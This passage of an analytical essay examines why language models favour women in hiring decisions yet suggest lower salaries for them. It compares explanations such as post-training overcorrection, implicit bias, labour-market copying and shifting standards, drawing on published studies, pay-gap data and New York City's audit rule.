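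Two other results fit the argument only with additional assumptions. In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and Gemini did not offer women less on average, so the correction would have to affect pay in some models but not others. And if post-training teaches a general lesson about protected groups, models should also rate Black candidates as more qualified but offer them less. In Nghiem and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 instead rarely chose Black men first but often offered them more than white men.

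Olmo 3 could be used to test this directly, because anyone can run the versions from before post-training and after each of its stages. A researcher could give every version the same résumés under women's and men's names, and ask in separate queries whom to hire and what to pay. If the overcorrection explanation is right, the pre-trained model should already suggest lower salaries for women, and post-training should raise their chances of selection much more than their pay. The main practical problem is that a pre-trained model may produce erratic salaries. Including a few example résumés with salaries in the prompt should help, as long as the examples don't link pay to gender.

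## Second explanation: direct questions miss implicit bias

Gerszberg and colleagues also suggested that their questions might give only a shallow view of the models. This could explain the whole double standard if models have learned to answer "how qualified is this candidate?" acceptably. A high rating for Emily Carter would then reveal little about what the model associates with women. A salary has no obviously acceptable value, so an association between women and lower pay could still affect it.

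As with overcorrection, the cause may be that post-training doesn't affect every kind of question. The preferences it adds largely disappear when inputs differ from those it covered, according to *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Developers have probably trained models on far more questions about whether women are competent than about what to pay a particular accountant. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly recommend testing models in many ways, including with "questions an LLM may not frequently encounter".

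### A surface answer or a real preference?

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people reveal when asked directly about a group, from implicit bias, which affects their behaviour but doesn't show in their direct answers. The second explanation is that post-training removed models' explicit bias against women but left their implicit bias.

This explanation resembles overcorrection, since in both, post-training shapes the hiring answers while an older association survives in the salaries. They differ on whether the hiring answers reflect a real preference for women. If they do, as overcorrection implies, the preference should appear in any decision where the model can detect the candidate's gender. If the favourable answers are superficial, the preference should fade or reverse once a question no longer looks like a test for discrimination.

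The higher hiring rate for women is harder to dismiss as "superficial" than their higher ratings are. A high rating can be mere politeness, but a model that answers "yes" to interviewing Emily has selected her, and an employer who follows its advice will interview her.

### Stereotypes in models that pass direct tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that a model can pass direct tests and still produce stereotypes. They first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found little or no bias. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to single anyone out, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

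They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. People tend to be faster when the pairings match a stereotype, even if they believe in equality. Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with a written task, in which the model gets a list of words and must write one of two names or group labels next to each. The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

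where $a$ and $b$ are the two labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the words stereotypically linked to each, and $N(a, X_a)$ is the number of words from $X_a$ that the model paired with $a$. A score of 1 means the pairings follow the stereotype completely, 0 means they don't follow it at all, and −1 means they reverse it.

In one answer, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1$, or about 0.43.

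Bai and colleagues ran about 33,600 prompts on eight post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. The models tended to link women with home, the humanities and words for powerlessness. These gender associations were moderate and weaker than those for race.

Bai and colleagues also tested how models make decisions. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running one workshop on weddings and one on management, and then suggest who should lead each. GPT-4 and most of the other models tended to give Ben the management workshop. The stereotypes were weaker when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 agreed 91 percent of the time that a female student should study science, compared with 100 percent for the humanities.

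The word pairings also predicted the decisions. Each one-point increase in GPT-4's bias score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and the decisions used the same themes as the word lists. It may have stayed consistent with the pairings it had just made. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between the tasks may make the test less realistic.

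### How much the word test can explain

These experiments support the claim that passing a direct test doesn't rule out stereotyped associations. They don't show that such associations lower women's salaries, because none of the gender tests involved recommending a salary. A model can associate Ben with management and still recommend the same pay for Julia in the same job.

The format can also exaggerate a slight leaning, as a forced choice between identical résumés can. A model that gives the stereotyped answer a probability of only 55 percent for each word will score 1 if it always writes the more likely name.

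Bai and colleagues found more bias when a model had to compare two people than when it judged one, which creates a bigger problem for the second explanation. If models had a hidden bias against women in hiring, they should choose more men when comparing two CVs. Rozado found the opposite, with a much clearer preference for women in pairs of CVs than in separate ratings.

A defender could reply that choosing the better of two candidates looks like a test for discrimination, while assigning workshops does not. That may be right, but then the subject of the question is what matters, and we can't tell from Bai and colleagues' results whether setting pay is more like assigning workshops or making hiring decisions.

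Models released since then still produce stereotyped pairings. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 study of medical decision-making, reported an average gender score of 0.40. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat scored higher overall than a much smaller model, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove the associations.

Reasoning can weaken these associations, though. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), some models produced fewer stereotyped pairings when they reasoned before answering, which brought the pairings closer to their answers to direct questions. *Could you be wrong* (2025) found that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings when prompted afterward to reconsider. But GPT-4 largely missed the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers. If a little reflection is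 enough to remove an association, it may be more accurate to call it "quick" than "deep".

### A parallel from research on dialect

Research on race found a similar split between direct and indirect questions. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives they most strongly associated with them were all positive, but the strongest associations for writers of African American English were all negative. The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs, and training on human feedback widened the gap between the direct and indirect results.

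Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Aligned but Blind*. They found that post-trained models often fail to represent race internally, so their training to treat racial groups fairly may never take effect.

This mechanism doesn't transfer easily to the double standard. Hofmann and colleagues disguised the group, whereas Gerszberg and colleagues used the same names and pronouns in every question. A model has the same evidence that Emily Carter is a woman whether it is rating her or setting her salary. So if something hides the importance of gender in the pay question, it must be the question itself.

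### From exam questions to salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this idea. Its three experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B moved from factual questions to questions about money.

In the first experiment, the researchers told each model to take on an identity, such as "You are a female", and gave it 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. They compared scores across sexes, ethnic groups and types of migrant. Of 720 comparisons, five were statistically significant, and only two remained so after they corrected for the number of tests.

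Next, the identity belonged to the user, who answered a question from the same test and asked the model whether the answer was correct. In every case where the results for women and men differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, even when the answers were wrong.

In the last experiment, the user asked what salary to request for a junior or senior specialist job in Denver, in one of five fields. Sorokovikova and colleagues collected 30 answers to each version of the question. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 (27.8 percent) were significant, and the researchers describe substantially lower salaries for women among these results. They also combined the identities with the highest average advice into one persona, a "male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, a "female Hispanic refugee". The first persona got significantly higher figures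 in 35 of 40 tests.

The total of 111 is weak evidence of gender bias on its own. Each model answered for ten combinations of field and seniority, and each combination allowed ten comparisons: one between the sexes, six between ethnic groups and three between types of migrant. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between women and men, so most of the significant ones must have concerned ethnicity or migration.

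The salary question may not have exposed a bias that was there all along, because the experiments also differed in other ways. A model that can name the capital of France should still be able to do so when assigned a female persona, so gender had very little room to affect the exam answers. A salary request leaves more room because it has no single correct answer. The first experiment also used each question once, while the last repeated the same request 30 times, which makes a small but consistent difference easier to detect.

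The answer-checking experiment is more interesting here because it reproduced something like the double standard. The models were more willing to accept women's answers but also recommended lower salaries for them. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that flawed post-training may have made the models more agreeable towards people who are often stereotyped. If so, the approval was superficial, as the second explanation requires, because a woman with a wrong answer gained nothing from being told it was right.

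Higher qualification ratings could reflect similar politeness. But in Sorokovikova and colleagues' experiment the woman was the user, and people and the models trained on their text tend to be more polite to someone they are talking to than about an absent job applicant. The experiment's salary figures were also advice to a candidate rather than an employer's offer.

### Hidden effects that favour women

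The best evidence against the second explanation comes from decisions where gender mattered but the model didn't mention it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied what they call unverbalised biases, using the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A factor counts as an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

1. Changing the factor shifts the model's decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount.
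2. In the cases where the decision changes, the model cites the factor as a reason no more than 30 percent of the time.

The researchers had a language model read a few applications and propose factors that might sway a biased person, rather than choosing the factors in advance. A model then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. For gender, this meant changes such as "Neil" to "Neila" or "He/him" to "She/her". The researchers measured each effect as the difference between the two versions' acceptance rates. To use invented numbers, if the model being tested accepted only the woman in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the man in 30, the effect would be 3 percentage points in favour of women.

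To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour certain applicants secretly in some runs and openly in others. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

They then tested seven models on hiring, loan applications and university admissions. In hiring, five models showed hidden gender effects of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast, which often discussed applicants' demographics openly, they counted 22 hidden gender effects across the three tasks, all favouring women.

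The 22 effects are not independent, because several come from changing gender in different ways for the same model and task. Together they cover 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Even so, if the models had a general hidden bias against women, some of these effects should have been against women.

A preference can therefore be missing from a model's stated reasons and still favour women, as it did here. Whether a preference is hidden also depends partly on how the model writes. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6 percent of its initial answers and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 percent, but that doesn't mean race influences GPT-4.1 more deeply.

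Someone who favours the second explanation can object that Arcuschin and colleagues hid gender only from the reasoning. The models were still asked whether to interview someone, and they may have learned to answer that kind of question acceptably. The objection is fair, but it concedes much of the overcorrection explanation. If training changes whom a model selects, without the model giving gender as a reason, then the preference for women is a real influence on its decisions, as that explanation claims. Comparisons of matched pre-trained and post-trained models already suggest that post-training strengthens the preference.

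Reasoning also seems to weaken the preference for women. Arcuschin and colleagues note that they found hiring effects of 3 to 5 percent, while Karvonen and Marks found effects of 6 to 12 percent with the same résumés. They also note that Karvonen and Marks found smaller biases when models reasoned first. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they also used different statistical methods. But if models favoured women only because they had worked out what a fair answer should look like, more reasoning should strengthen the preference.

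In the loan decisions, five of the seven models had hidden effects that favoured female applicants by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. This is evidence against another version of the argument, in which any question about money brings out the bias against women. The bias may depend instead on whether the model gives a yes-or-no answer or chooses an amount. A researcher could test this by asking the models how much to lend each applicant, or at what interest rate.

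Arcuschin and colleagues didn't test salaries, so we can't tell from this whether a hidden bias affects them. Their hiring task also covered only one software engineering job, so the preference for women might not hold for nurses or carpenters. They mention overcorrection as a possible cause but say they have no direct evidence for it.

### Is a pay question deeper or just different?

The argument that the pay question reveals a deeper bias is circular, because it relies on that question producing the result people expect from a biased model. If we treat the lower salaries as the true bias because they disadvantage women, and dismiss the higher ratings as a surface answer because they don't, then no result could show that a model really favours women.

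A pay question is direct in the sense psychologists use, because it names the candidate and asks what she should earn, and the answer matters to her. Bai and colleagues' word test is indirect because nobody's interests depend on whether a model pairs "office" with Ben or Julia. If the pay gap appeared only because models failed to detect that fairness was at stake, reminding them should shrink it, but reminders mostly didn't do so in Keita and colleagues' experiment.

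A better standard is whether a test predicts what the model will do in the situation someone cares about. An employer who uses a model to shortlist applicants needs to know whom it selects, while one who uses it to draft offers needs to know what salaries it proposes. Neither measure is more valid in general. To call the pay question a deeper measure of bias, a researcher would have to show that it also predicts other behaviour, such as whom the model recommends for promotion or how it describes a woman's work in a performance review.

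Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the predictive value of implicit bias is disputed for people as well as for models. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* points out that the size of an effect depends on whether researchers sample across prompts, training runs or models, and that without agreed standards a large effect isn't hard to find. A pay gap that appears under one wording and disappears under another would be poor evidence of an underlying bias.

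Researchers could test the second explanation by measuring three things in a couple of dozen models: how strongly each model associates women with low pay in a word test, how it rates women's résumés, and what salaries it suggests for them. If the explanation is right, the models with the strongest associations should have the largest pay gaps, while their ratings should depend much less on the associations. Researchers could also copy the workshop question by describing two equally qualified candidates and two vacancies, one paying $80,000 and the other $75,000, and asking who should take which. If models gave Jacob the better-paid job more often, that would be evidence that they associate gender with pay outside the usual salary question. No published study seems to have run either test.

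### What an audit of selection rates would miss

Whichever explanation is right, a test of selection alone can miss lower pay. New York City's bias audits show how this could happen. Local Law 144 requires an audit at least once a year for any automated hiring tool in use, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) published the final rule in April 2023.

The rule, *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, requires an independent auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then calculates

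$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In the rule's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are about 48 and 47 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.

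If a tool selected women 14.46 percent more often than men, as in Gerszberg and colleagues' combined results, the men's impact ratio would be $1/1.1446$, or about 0.87. The city's rule sets no pass mark, but American employers customarily compare such ratios with four-fifths, or 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines. The men's ratio would be above that threshold, and would fall to 0.8 only if the tool selected women 25 percent more often than men.

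A real audit would not reproduce these figures exactly, because it normally uses records of past applicants, who differ in more than gender. If the women who applied were better qualified, a tool could select them at the same rate as men and still be biased against them. Dunham's (2026) trade-press article, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass audits while discriminating by race and role.

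The rule does not require auditors to measure pay. If the same tool also suggested salaries, it could offer every woman less than a man with the same résumé without changing any figure in the audit. Extending the four-fifths threshold to pay wouldn't help much, because even the widest gap that Gerszberg and colleagues found, 89 cents on the dollar, would pass.

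## Third explanation: models copy the labour market

A model might favour Emily Carter in hiring and still suggest a lower salary for her because whether to hire her is a question about merit, which it can judge from her résumé, while what to pay her is closer to a question about what someone like her earns. Women earn less than men in the labour market that the training text describes. On this view, the model is forecasting a salary and has no hidden opinion of women. The explanation also doesn't require post-training to have corrected the hiring answer but missed the salary one.

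Keita and colleagues compare their salary gaps, which favoured men, with the interview decisions studied by Karvonen and Marks, which favoured women. They argue that the results need not conflict, because an interview decision and a salary estimate are different outputs. This is close to the labour-market explanation, but they did not test why the outputs differ.

The view depends on the difference between predicting and recommending. Write $r$ for everything on the résumé except gender. A model that predicts pay estimates

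$$E[\text{pay} \mid r, \text{woman}] \quad \text{and} \quad E[\text{pay} \mid r, \text{man}]$$

that is, the average pay of women and of men with that résumé. A recommendation that ignores gender uses only $E[\text{pay} \mid r]$, which is the same for Emily and Jacob. If employers pay women less than men with the same résumé, an accurate predictor will give Emily a lower figure without any view of what she deserves.

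Gerszberg and colleagues asked models for an offer, not a prediction: "What is the total annual compensation that you offer?" So this explanation works only if models treat a request for an offer as a request for a forecast. That is plausible for a pre-trained model, since the most likely number in an offer letter to Emily is the one such letters usually contain. It is less obvious for the models in the study, because post-training is supposed to teach a model to do what the user asks.

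### The same pattern among human employers

Both halves of the double standard also appear in the human labour market. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared their models with past correspondence experiments, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers. In those experiments, women received about 4 percent more positive responses than equally qualified men. Yet American women who work full time earn roughly 16 to 18 percent less than men.

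But these figures describe different people, so they don't show that any one employer prefers a woman and then pays her less. The 4 percent is an average over fictitious applicants for jobs the researchers chose, while the earnings figures cover real full-time workers.

The models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison favoured women by 13 percent, about three times the human figure. Copying the labour market could explain why the models favoured women, but not why they did so more strongly than humans. The comparison of pre-trained and post-trained models suggests that post-training accounts for much of that difference.

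The results for race are harder to reconcile with copying. Human employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32 percent fewer positive responses than white ones, but the post-trained models favoured Black candidates by 9 percent. Copying could still explain the salaries alone if the hiring answers are real judgements of merit, but then human employers' preference for women would not help explain the models' preference for them.

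### Which pay gap should a model reproduce?

The most familiar pay gap compares all women who work full time with all men who do. In 2024, women working full time all year earned 80.9 percent of what men did, according to Marketplace's *gender wage gap widened in 2024 for second year in a row* (2025). In 2025, they earned nearly 84 percent, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*.

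A separate official series, based on weekly earnings, moved the other way, from 82.7 cents in 2024 to 82.1 in 2025 (Institute for Women's Policy Research, 2026). It was back to about 84 cents in the third quarter of 2026, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026).

These raw gaps reflect both the different jobs men and women hold and any difference in pay for the same job. Suppose a firm employs ten men and ten women. Male managers earn $100,000 and male assistants $60,000, and the firm pays women 2 percent less in each role. Six of the men and four of the women are managers, and the rest are assistants. The men then average $84,000 and the women $74,480, a raw gap of 11 percent, even though women earn only 2 percent less than men in the same role.

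A matched-résumé test can reproduce only the 2 percent gap, because Emily and Jacob have the same job history. The 16-cent gap that Gerszberg and colleagues used for comparison is therefore the wrong benchmark. Comparing women and men within an occupation is better, but they can still differ in experience and seniority. IWPR found that women earned at least 5 percent less than men in over four-fifths of occupations, but it did not adjust for those differences.

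The right benchmark is the adjusted gap, the pay gap that remains after researchers account for qualifications. *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) cites Blau and Kahn's 2017 estimate of around 10 percent for the United States. That is about half the raw gap, and it has changed little in 30 years. But researchers can adjust only for what their data record, and a résumé contains more information than most surveys do.

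Roussille's own data come from Hired.com, a recruitment platform for well-paid engineering jobs, and are much closer to a matched-résumé test. Candidates post a profile and an "ask", the salary they want. An interested firm sends a "bid", the salary it would pay, before interviewing the candidate. If it later hires the candidate, the platform records the final salary. Making a bid is almost the same task as answering the pay question, except that the firm can also see the ask.

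| Measure | How much lower for women |
|---|---|
| American full-time workers, raw annual gap, 2025 | about 16% |
| American workers, adjusted for qualifications | about 10% |
| Hired.com asks, adjusted for résumé | 2.9% |
| Hired.com bids, adjusted for résumé | 2.2% |
| Hired.com final offers, adjusted for résumé | 1.4% |
| Models tested by Gerszberg and colleagues, all fields pooled | under 3% |
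| Models tested by Keita and colleagues | 1.0 to 2.8% |

The models' gaps are about the same size as the gap in firms' bids, though far smaller than the raw gap, so their small size is not a good objection to the copying view. The match is not strong support for that view either, because Hired.com covers one kind of work and only about a fifth of its candidates are women, while both sets of models read résumés from 24 fields. If the general figure of 10 percent is the better benchmark for those résumés, the models reproduced only a fraction of it. Part of the gap that Keita and colleagues found also came from the gendered descriptions, not from the candidate's name or pronouns.

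### Do firms choose women because they cost less?

Economists have two explanations for how employers can prefer women yet pay them less. In the first, the lower pay causes the preference, because a firm that cares only about profit will hire Emily over Jacob if she will do the same work for less.

Roussille's study allows a rough test of this. Until mid-2018, candidates typed the salary they wanted into an empty box. The platform then began filling in the box for software engineers in San Francisco with the median bid that similar candidates had received over the previous 12 months. Women asked for more, and the gender gaps in asks, bids and final offers all fell to zero. If firms had been choosing women because they were cheaper, women should then have received fewer bids. Roussille found no discernible drop in the number of bids or final offers they received. But women had been only a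 few percent cheaper, so the study might have missed a small drop.

In the second, women ask for less and employers offer them less as a result. Women on Hired.com asked for 2.9 percent less than men with comparable résumés, or $3,830 a year on average. Once Roussille accounted for asking salaries, the gap in bids disappeared. This was also true among candidates competing for the same job, so the result was not only due to women attracting bids from firms with lower-paid jobs. The evidence best fits the explanation that women underestimated the market rate for their résumés, a mistake that the filled-in median corrected.

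Copying the labour market explains why models pay women less but not why they rate women as more qualified, which would need a separate cause. This does little to weaken the explanation, because it treats hiring and pay as separate questions.

Training text is also more likely to contain evidence that women ask for less than evidence that employers hire women to save money. People discuss their salaries online, ask how much to request and describe their negotiations. If women mention lower figures than men in similar jobs, a model can learn the association directly. Few employers would write that they hired a woman because she was cheaper. A model might still learn the idea from discussions of discrimination, but its training text would contain fewer examples of an employer acting on it.

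If models learn from what women ask for, they may be copying a mistake. Women on Hired.com could get the market rate by requesting it, so a model that suggested a lower figure to a woman would be repeating women's underestimates of what firms were willing to pay. Born and colleagues tested four models on advice about what salary to ask for, and all four recommended lower targets for women.

### Where the copy doesn't match

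The biggest problem for the copying view is that the pay gap varies so much between models. In Born and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of almost $16,000, about ten times as large as Llama 3.3 70B's, though every model received the same task. The four models can't all be accurate copies of one market if their gaps differ this much. Claude's gap is also about four times the average ask gap on Hired.com, although the two amounts aren't strictly comparable because the jobs were different. Born and colleagues suggest that how strongly a model distinguishes between women and men depends on features of the model and the situation.

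The models may have learned from different text, or post-training may have changed how much weight they give to gender. But if post-training determines whether the gap is $1,600 or $16,000, the labour market explains little more than the gap's direction.

Some models show no gap at all. GPT-4 and Gemini did not offer women less on average in Gerszberg and colleagues' study.

Models also distort the labour market when they describe it. Van der Linden and colleagues had four models invent workers, who were more segregated by gender across occupations than real American workers are. That result concerns jobs rather than pay, but it is still a problem for this explanation. Inventing a typical worker is closer to describing the labour market than making a pay offer is, so if models copy the market anywhere, they should do it when inventing workers.

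The order of racial groups in Keita and colleagues' results doesn't match the market's order either. When the researchers ranked the versions of each résumé by estimated salary, the Asian versions ranked highest on average, and the white and Native American versions lowest. Rugaber's report gives median household incomes of $126,300 for Asian, $96,710 for white, $73,260 for Hispanic and $59,980 for Black households in 2025. A model that copied those differences would put the Asian versions first, as these models did, but it would not put the white versions near the bottom.

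Household income is a crude guide to individual pay, and the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled any minority background. In a separate check, four models identified only 8 percent of the white versions as white, and for most of the others they answered that they couldn't tell. Some of the added affiliations could also have looked like professional experience. Even so, it would be odd for models to copy the market's treatment of gender and not its treatment of race.

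The estimates also changed with the role the researchers gave the model. Calling the model a senior human-resources expert instead of an ordinary recruiter raised Llama's average salary estimate by 7.2 percent and lowered Mistral's by 9.4 percent. In four of the five models, the change was two to four times as large as the gender gap. Some runs also used different technical settings, so the role may not explain the whole change. But if a model were simply reproducing a market rate, its estimates should be similar in both roles.

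A stricter test would compare occupations. For each occupation $o$, let $m_o$ be the adjusted pay gap in the labour market and $g_o$ the model's gap on matched résumés, and fit the line

$$g_o = \alpha + \beta m_o$$

If the model copies the market, $\beta$ should be positive, and close to 1 if the copy is accurate. If it applies the same discount to women everywhere, $\beta$ will be near 0 and the gap will show up in $\alpha$. Roussille's data suggest a similar test within one occupation. Women asked for between 8.5 percent less and 2.1 percent more than men, depending on the candidates compared. The ask gap was largest among candidates who had more experience, fewer credentials and no current job. A model that learned from what women ask for should show its widest gaps on résumés like those.

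### Telling the model what the job pays

If a model gives Emily a lower figure because it has to guess the market rate, supplying the rate should shrink the gap. Neither Gerszberg and colleagues nor Keita and colleagues included a market rate, budget or salary band in their prompts. Keita and colleagues also did not name a vacancy or an employer. They told the senior expert that it used "standardized frameworks" to assess salaries, but gave it no figures.

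Results from Hired.com suggest that the way salary information is presented matters. Filling in a single median closed the gap between women and men. In another trial on the platform, candidates saw salary data but still chose their own figure, according to Quartz's *A website had a novel idea to fix the gender pay gap*. Men tended to choose figures in the upper half, and women asked for 9.3 percent less than men. The gap was smaller among candidates who had seen no data.

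A salary band could affect a model in the same way. If the model is told that an accountant's job pays between $70,000 and $90,000, it might suggest $82,000 for Jacob and $80,000 for Emily. It would have less room to suggest different salaries if it were given a single figure of $80,000.

Even if the gap closed, that would not prove the model had been copying the market. A number in the prompt tends to pull every answer towards it, which could hide a gap with any cause. A better test would contradict the usual pattern, for example by telling the model that women in this occupation earn 3 percent more than men with the same experience. A model that was forecasting salaries should then give Emily a higher salary than Jacob, while a model that just associates women with lower worth should be less likely to do so.

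Researchers could also ask models in some prompts what an employer would probably pay the candidate, and in others what the employer should pay. If models distinguish the two questions, the pay gap between men and women should be larger in answers to the first. If the gaps are equal, models may be treating both questions as requests for a forecast, although an association that affects every salary they give could produce the same result.

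The same change would work for hiring. A researcher could ask how likely an employer is to interview a candidate, instead of asking whether to interview them. A model that forecasts human behaviour accurately should give women a lead of only about 4 percent and put Black candidates well behind white ones, reversing the preference that Wang, Shen and Thaler found. That result would be good evidence that models can represent the labour market as it is but do something else when asked to judge merit.

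### When a prediction becomes an offer

If the copying view is right and the model's lower figure for Emily is an accurate forecast, giving that figure to a researcher studying pay does no harm. The model could even help Emily by telling her that women with her résumé tend to get less and that she should ask for what men get. But an employer who copies the figure into an offer letter makes the forecast come true.

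Even an accurate forecast doesn't justify the lower offer, because the employer is asking what the job is worth, and Emily would do the same work as Jacob. The forecast is also an average over women with her résumé, and Emily herself may know the market rate and plan to ask for it.

The first number in a negotiation has a lot of influence. On Hired.com, candidates' résumés alone accounted for 82 percent of the variation in firms' bids, and adding the salary they asked for raised that to 95 percent. Roussille studied candidates' requests rather than a model's suggestions, but a recruiter who starts from a model's figure may also stay close to it.

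Small differences in starting pay also grow over time. If Jacob starts on $80,000 and Emily on 2.2 percent less, and both get 3 percent raises each year, she will have earned about $20,000 less than him after ten years. Her salary may then appear in the surveys and online posts from which later models learn what women earn.

A gap of this size could easily go unnoticed. Keita and colleagues note that the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive requires an employer to carry out a joint pay assessment when a gap of at least 5 percent within a category of workers has no objective justification. They cite the figure only for context, since the directive does not set a standard for language models. But an employer that followed the models in their study exactly would pay women 1 to 3 percent less than men with matching résumés, which is below that threshold.

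## Fourth explanation: ratings and salaries use different standards

Unlike the labour-market explanation, the fourth explanation attributes both the higher ratings and the lower salaries to one cause, low expectations of women. If a model has lower expectations of female accountants, it gives Emily Carter a high rating because her résumé looks impressive for a woman. Her salary is in dollars, which are worth the same whoever receives them, so the same low expectations reduce it.

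This explanation is the shifting-standards model, a theory from social psychology that Biernat, Manis and Nelson introduced in 1991 with experiments on height, weight and income. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Monica Biernat explains it using the Obamas. Michelle Obama is 5 feet 11 inches and Barack Obama is 6 feet 1, but people may call her "very tall" and him only "tall" because they compare her with other women and him with other men.

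The theory distinguishes subjective scales from objective ones. On a subjective scale, such as "very qualified" or a score out of 10, the meaning of an answer can change with the group of the person being rated. An objective scale uses units that are the same for everyone, such as inches, dollars or test scores. Only the units are objective, so a salary offer in dollars can be as prejudiced as any adjective. According to the theory, the stereotype shows on objective scales.

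### Tall women and successful women

When people rated height in words, they judged women and men equally "tall", but when they estimated it in feet and inches, they judged the men taller. The same shift appears when people convert words into inches. Biernat and Danaher (2011), in *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains*, cite a 1986 experiment in which people estimated that men described as "tall" were almost 8 inches taller than women described as "tall".

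The income experiment is closer to the double standard. *The Experience of Shifting Standards for Women Athletes* (Wagaman, 2009) describes how participants looked at photographs of women and men. Some estimated each person's salary, and others rated how financially successful the person was. The salary estimates were $9,000 higher for men, but the ratings of financial success were higher for women. Each participant used only one scale, much as a language model in Gerszberg and colleagues' study answered each question in a separate query. But the participants were guessing what strangers earned, not deciding what anyone should be paid, and a guess that men earned more would have been right on average.

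A 1997 experiment by Biernat and Kobrynowicz avoids that problem because the man and woman it compared had identical applications for a job as chief of staff. Participants judged the woman more competent but expected the man to do better on tests of job skills.

People also seem to shift standards when they interpret comments about themselves. Biernat and Danaher had 46 white undergraduates write an email as the president of a student organisation, then sent them all the same lukewarm feedback on their leadership. Women and men found it equally negative. They then estimated the letter grade and the amount of money, from $25 to $125 in $25 steps, that the evaluator would have given them. On a five-point index combining the two answers, women averaged 1.96 and men 2.58. If the gap was the same for both answers, women expected about $15 less. The study was small, and every participant received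 feedback, so the women might have given lower estimates than the men even without it.

### Cheers for women, places for men

Low expectations can make it easier for a woman to pass the first stage of hiring but harder to pass the last. According to Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment*, women in male-dominated work may need less evidence of competence to meet the minimum standard, but more to convince people that they have the ability. An employer who expects little of female engineers might shortlist a woman after one good reference, because she has already exceeded expectations, but want three more before hiring her. In a 2001 experiment by Biernat and Fuegen, women were more likely than men to make the shortlist but less likely to get the job.

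Biernat and Vescio tested the idea with softball in 2002. Participants played the manager of a mixed team and saw photographs of nine women and nine men whom other people had judged equally athletic. They picked 13 of the 18 for the team, putting ten in the starting line-up and three on the bench. They also estimated batting averages and said how they would react if a given player hit a single. Miller and Williams (2010), in *Competence vs. Legacy*, report that men were less likely to be benched, while participants said they would cheer more for a woman who hit a single. Wagaman adds that men were also more likely to make the team. The two accounts agree that men were favored for places and women were cheered more, but they conflict on whether men or women were rated more athletic.

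Psychologists call a place on the team a zero-sum outcome, because giving it to one player means denying it to another. Praise such as cheering is not zero-sum, since a manager can cheer for everyone. The theory predicts that women will get more praise than men but fewer places, because handing out scarce places forces a direct comparison between the sexes.

Biernat's SPSP essay gives two more examples of what the psychologist Theresa Vescio calls "praise but no raise". In one, people praised female subordinates more than comparable men for their work on an academic task but were less likely to make them team captain. In the other, supervisors at a Wall Street law firm wrote more favourable comments about junior women than about junior men, but gave the women lower scores on the numerical ratings that counted towards promotion.

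The law firm's numerical ratings favoured men, perhaps because the supervisors knew that the numbers would determine who got promoted. This makes the theory harder to apply to language models. A model's rating from 1 to 10 looks subjective, because its meaning depends on what "qualified" means, but the format of a scale alone doesn't show whether an evaluator will shift standards on it. Researchers would have to test whether a model does so when it rates qualifications.

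### How one stereotype produces both gaps

Suppose an evaluator expects the typical male accountant to be worth $77,000 a year and the typical female accountant $72,000. Emily and Jacob have the same résumé, which on its own points to $82,000. The evaluator doesn't fully trust it and falls back partly on the expectation for the group. If $S$ is the value the résumé points to, $E_g$ is the expectation for group $g$ and $w$ is the weight the evaluator puts on the résumé, the estimated value of the candidate is

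$$V_g = wS + (1-w)E_g$$

With $w = 0.6$, Jacob comes out at $80,000 and Emily at $78,000, and the evaluator offers them those salaries.

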